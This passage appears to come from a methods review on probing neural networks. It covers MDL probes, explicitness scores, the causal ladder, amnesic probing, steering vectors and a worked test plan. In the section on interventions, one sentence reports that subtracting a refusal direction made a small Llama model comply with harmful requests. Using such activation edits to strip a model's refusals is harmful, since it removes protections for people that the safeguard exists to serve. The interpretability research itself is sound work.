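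Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. Eight were more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but in all ten the random tags had a far greater code length, meaning they took more bits to send. The first layer also ranked ahead of the second by code length with every random seed, while the ranking by accuracy changed with the seed.

A second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights directly and prunes neurons that add more bits than they save. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 neurons each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random tags. The two methods gave very similar code lengths. The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe, retrained on growing shares of the data.

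Code lengths are comparable only for the same labels and the same number of examples. If a concept is missing from the representation, no probe can be expected to produce a shorter code than the label frequencies alone would give. But a short code does not show that the probe found the intended concept, because the probe could have learned an easy correlate instead.

### A single score for ease of use

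Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, vary the size of the probe instead of the amount of data. They plot the lowest held-out loss at each capacity κ and summarise the curve in a score that they call explicitness:

E = 1 − A / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(L_base − L_best)]

L_base is the loss of a guess that ignores the representation, and L_best is the lowest possible loss, which is often zero. A is the area between the curve and the lowest loss the probes reach on this representation, measured up to the capacity at which they reach it.

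Suppose that capacity runs from 0 (a linear probe) to 4, and that a guess has a loss of one bit.

| Concept | Loss at capacities 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly decodable | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or of two activations | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| Needs ever larger probes | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0 |
| Missing | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

A concept that is missing from the representation gets the same explicitness score as one that is linearly decodable, because extra probe capacity doesn't lower the loss in either case. Explicitness must therefore be reported with the lowest loss, which *DCI-ES* reports as "informativeness", with 1 as the best value. When Eastwood and colleagues tested a representation made of the true labels plus noise, explicitness was 0.99 even though the noise limited informativeness to 0.89.

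They also probed photographs of a robotic arm for seven properties, such as an object's colour and the camera's height. With MLP probes, raw pixels and a pretrained ResNet18 had the same explicitness (0.82) and informativeness (0.99). These equal scores don't show that the pixels were as convenient to use, because capacity here excludes the weights a linear probe would have, and a linear probe on raw pixels has far more weights than one on ResNet18's 512 activations. When the probes used random features of the input, explicitness was 0.58 for ResNet18 and 0.44 for the pixels.

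Across 30 representations of the same photographs, explicitness still had a correlation of 0.96 with the performance of linear probes on 14 other tasks. The score also depends on the scale used for capacity, though switching from a logarithmic to a linear scale changed the ranking of representations only for raw pixels with MLP probes.

### Reading the results together

If every probe fails, from the simplest to the largest, but the same probes can recover a concept known to be present, the target concept is either missing or encoded in a form the largest probe can't decode. The range of probes tried is therefore part of the result. Failure of an MLP with 1,000 hidden units is stronger evidence that the concept is missing than failure of a linear probe, but neither could recover a well-encrypted concept.

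If a linear probe fails but an MLP probe succeeds, the network may store the concept nonlinearly, or the MLP may have computed the concept from simpler information. Running the same probes on word vectors and on a randomly initialised network helps to decide between these explanations. If the MLP beats the linear probe by ten points on both the trained network and the random one, the lead probably comes from the MLP. If the lead appears only with trained weights, nonlinear storage is more likely. A linear probe can also fail because of the choice of labels. On Othello-GPT, linear probes failed with the labels "black" and "white" but succeeded with "mine" and "yours".

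If a linear probe and an MLP probe both succeed with about the same score, the concept is linearly decodable and the MLP's extra capacity adds nothing. The experimenter still has to test under distribution shift whether the probes rely on a correlate of the concept, because an MLP can use the same correlate as a linear probe. If the MLP does worse than the linear probe, it has usually overfitted, and more labels or stronger regularization may close the gap.

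### The causal ladder

The measurements so far cannot show whether the network uses the concept. Joshi and colleagues use the causal ladder, a scheme from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, to classify claims about networks. They illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Rung | Question about refusal | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict whether the model refuses? | p(y \| h) ≠ p(y) |
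| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | p(y \| do(h = h′)) ≠ p(y) |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this particular request if its activations had been different? | y for this request, with h replaced by h′ |

Here "do" means that the experimenter sets the activations instead of observing them. However accurate a probe is, it shows only association, which is the first rung. An intervention supports the claim that changing the layer in a certain way changes refusals on the prompts tested.

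The hardest claims to support are counterfactual ones, which say that the network's answer would have changed if the concept had been different. An experimenter can rerun a request with a vector replaced and observe the answer, but also needs to know what else the replacement changed. Joshi and colleagues argue that this takes a causal model of the network, which most studies do not have.

They also had language models rate the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of neural networks. In 53.5 per cent of the claims, readers could take the language as stronger than the method allowed. In 12 per cent, the wording was two levels too strong, typically because a paper reported a probe result with a verb such as "encodes". The models' ratings agreed only moderately with one another. Some of the wording is also conventional, and excluding those cases lowers the share from 53.5 to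 47 per cent.

### Decodable but unnecessary

A network can encode information that its task does not require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), by Ravichander and colleagues, compared networks trained on tasks that required a property, such as the tense of a verb or the number of a subject, with networks trained on tasks that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both, even when the networks had learned their word vectors from scratch.

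In the same year, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing a property from BERT's representations and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier for the property and subtracted the part of each vector that lay along the classifier's weights:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

After this step w·h′ = 0 for every input, so that classifier gives every input the same score. They then trained a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeated the step until no linear classifier did more than one point better than always choosing the most common label. For properties with several labels, each round removed one direction per label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

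The next table gives results for BERT's last layer, which has 768 dimensions. Before any removal, word prediction was about 94 per cent accurate.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
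| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing the directions that probes used to recover the 12 part-of-speech tags damaged word prediction much more than removing random directions, which is good evidence that word prediction depended on them. Probes also recovered the starts and ends of phrases with accuracy well above the 59 per cent that constant guessing would give, but removing the directions they used did not harm word prediction. Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing any 738 of the 768 dimensions destroys nearly all the information in the representation.

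In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 per cent. So BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when guessing a word from context. Removing part-of-speech information from masked words lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 per cent. Knowing a missing word's part of speech narrows the choice much more for a conjunction than for a noun, because there are few conjunctions and thousands of nouns.

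### Predicting where steering works

An experimenter can also add a concept instead of removing it. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to push its output towards a chosen answer. A common choice is the difference between the average activations for prompts with that answer and the average activations for other prompts.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (by Jayadev Billa) tests whether simple measurements can show in advance where this will work. A_lin is the accuracy of the predicted next token when the model's output layer reads an intermediate vector directly, and A_mlp is the accuracy after a small trained MLP has corrected the vector. The difference between them is the probe gap:

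Δ = A_mlp − A_lin

The linear probe's accuracy, A_lin, predicts whether steering will work, and the gap between it and the MLP probe's accuracy, A_mlp, helps explain failures. Steering should work where A_lin is high. If both accuracies are low, the answer is probably not available at that layer, and steering should fail. If only A_mlp is high, the output layer cannot yet read the answer directly, so a simple steering vector should also fail.

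In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the two accuracies for simple sums such as "2 + 5 =" were 0 and 0.88 at layer 18. By layer 23, where steering worked best, they were 0.69 and 0.89. Billa also tried to steer prompts about London towards Paris. Steering at the middle layer, where A_lin was zero, changed nothing. At layer 22, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

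Billa also compared 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia". Across five models, a concept's highest A_lin had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Some of this correlation comes from the many concepts for which both numbers were near zero. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

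Ordinary linear probes were a poor guide to where steering would work. They were more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer of Gemma, including early layers where steering had no effect. For sequences such as days of the week, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the probability of the chosen answer by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. High probe accuracy may also have been easy to achieve. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the chosen answer, so if the probe had to separate these from the rest, always guessing "other" would be right 98 per cent of the time.

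As with any powerful probe, the MLP used to measure the probe gap can supply answers that the model had not stored. On geography prompts, the MLP-corrected vectors gave the right answer every time, although Gemma itself was right only 60 per cent of the time. The MLP must have supplied some of those answers, so the gap of 0.72 overstates what the model had stored. Both measurements also work only for concepts whose answer is a single token, which rules out many of the concepts that people probe for.

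### What interventions can get wrong

An intervention may change more than the intended concept. Kumar and colleagues showed that a probe's direction often includes unrelated features, so removing the direction also removes part of those features. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving BERT's output layer the true labels after the removal and retraining it. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 part-of-speech tags but reached only 74 per cent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information. Full recovery suggests that little else was lost, but retraining may repair some of the damage.

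An intervention can also change too little. Elazar and colleagues removed only the information that a linear classifier could find. When they removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers and let the rest of the network run as usual, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The network had evidently rebuilt most of the property from what remained. So if removing a concept has no effect on the output, the network may have recovered the concept, or a second pathway may carry the same information.

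Steering has the opposite weakness, because a large enough push in some direction may produce the desired answer even if the model never uses that direction on ordinary inputs. Joshi and colleagues call a successful steering vector a "control handle" and warn that it may combine several concepts. Billa found that subtracting a direction for refusal made a small Llama model comply with harmful requests, but at four or more times the strength, its answers broke down into repetition.

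A failed attempt at steering is also only weak evidence that the network does not use a concept. For the concept of odd and even numbers, A_lin reached 0.27 in Gemma, but steering had almost no effect. When Billa passed the steering vector through the output layer, more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than the intended one. Another vector for the same concept might have worked.

The experimenter can easily reduce some of these errors by both adding and removing the concept, comparing each change with random changes of the same size, and measuring the effect on unrelated prompts. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both addition and removal because an effect from adding a concept shows only that the change is sufficient to alter the output. Other parts of the network may be able to produce the same behaviour without it.

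### A test plan for one concept

Suppose a researcher wants to know if layer 15 of a language model encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The researcher is trying to explain the model's choice between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet".

The researcher writes 4,000 phrases in four equal groups, one for each combination of singular and plural in the subject and the noun nearest the verb. A probe that reads only the nearest noun will be right half the time. No noun in the test set appears in the training set. The researcher checks that the model usually chooses the right verb, and fixes the layer, the position (the last token of the phrase) and the sizes of the probes in advance.

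The researcher fits a logistic regression on the training phrases, scores it on the test phrases, and uses a permutation test to assess significance. The researcher also trains the same kind of probe to predict whether the nearest noun is singular or plural, to check that the method can find a concept that is very likely present. Fitting probes on a randomly initialised copy of the model shows how much of the score is due to the model's training.

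The researcher next trains MLP probes of increasing width, each with a shuffled-target control and a matching probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If probes on two layers or models have similar accuracy, the researcher compares their online code lengths.

**New sentences.** All the probes then face phrases with a different structure, such as "The keys that the man lost", without retraining.

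**Intervention.** If the linear probe has worked so far, the researcher moves each vector along the probe's weights until its score equals the average score s of phrases with the opposite number:

h′ = h + [(s − w·h − b) / ‖w‖²] w

The researcher moves the vector h along w until the probe's score, w·h′ + b, equals a chosen value s. This leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. The model then continues from the altered vector h′, and the researcher records the change in the log-odds of "are" against "is". For comparison, the researcher also moves h the same distance in random directions. The researcher separately removes the direction w from h, and measures the effect on unrelated text of both setting the score and removing the direction.

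| Outcome | What the researcher may write |
|---|---|
| Every probe stays at chance, but the check on the nearest noun succeeds | "We did not find subject number at layer 15 with probes up to this size and this many examples." |
| Only the MLPs succeed, and they do equally well on the random copy | "An MLP can recover subject number from layer 15, but we found no contribution from training." |
| Only the MLPs succeed, and they do much better than on the random copy | "Subject number is recoverable from layer 15 by an MLP, but our linear probe did not recover it." |
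| The linear probe succeeds on familiar structures and fails on new ones | "A linear probe predicts subject number in phrases of the kind it was trained on, and may rely on a correlate." |
| The linear probe succeeds on both, but the interventions do no more than random changes | "Subject number is linearly decodable at layer 15. Changing the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the verb." |
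| The linear probe succeeds on both, and moving the vectors changes the verb with little effect on unrelated text | "Subject number is linearly decodable at layer 15, and moving activations along the probe's direction changes the verb on the phrases we tested." |
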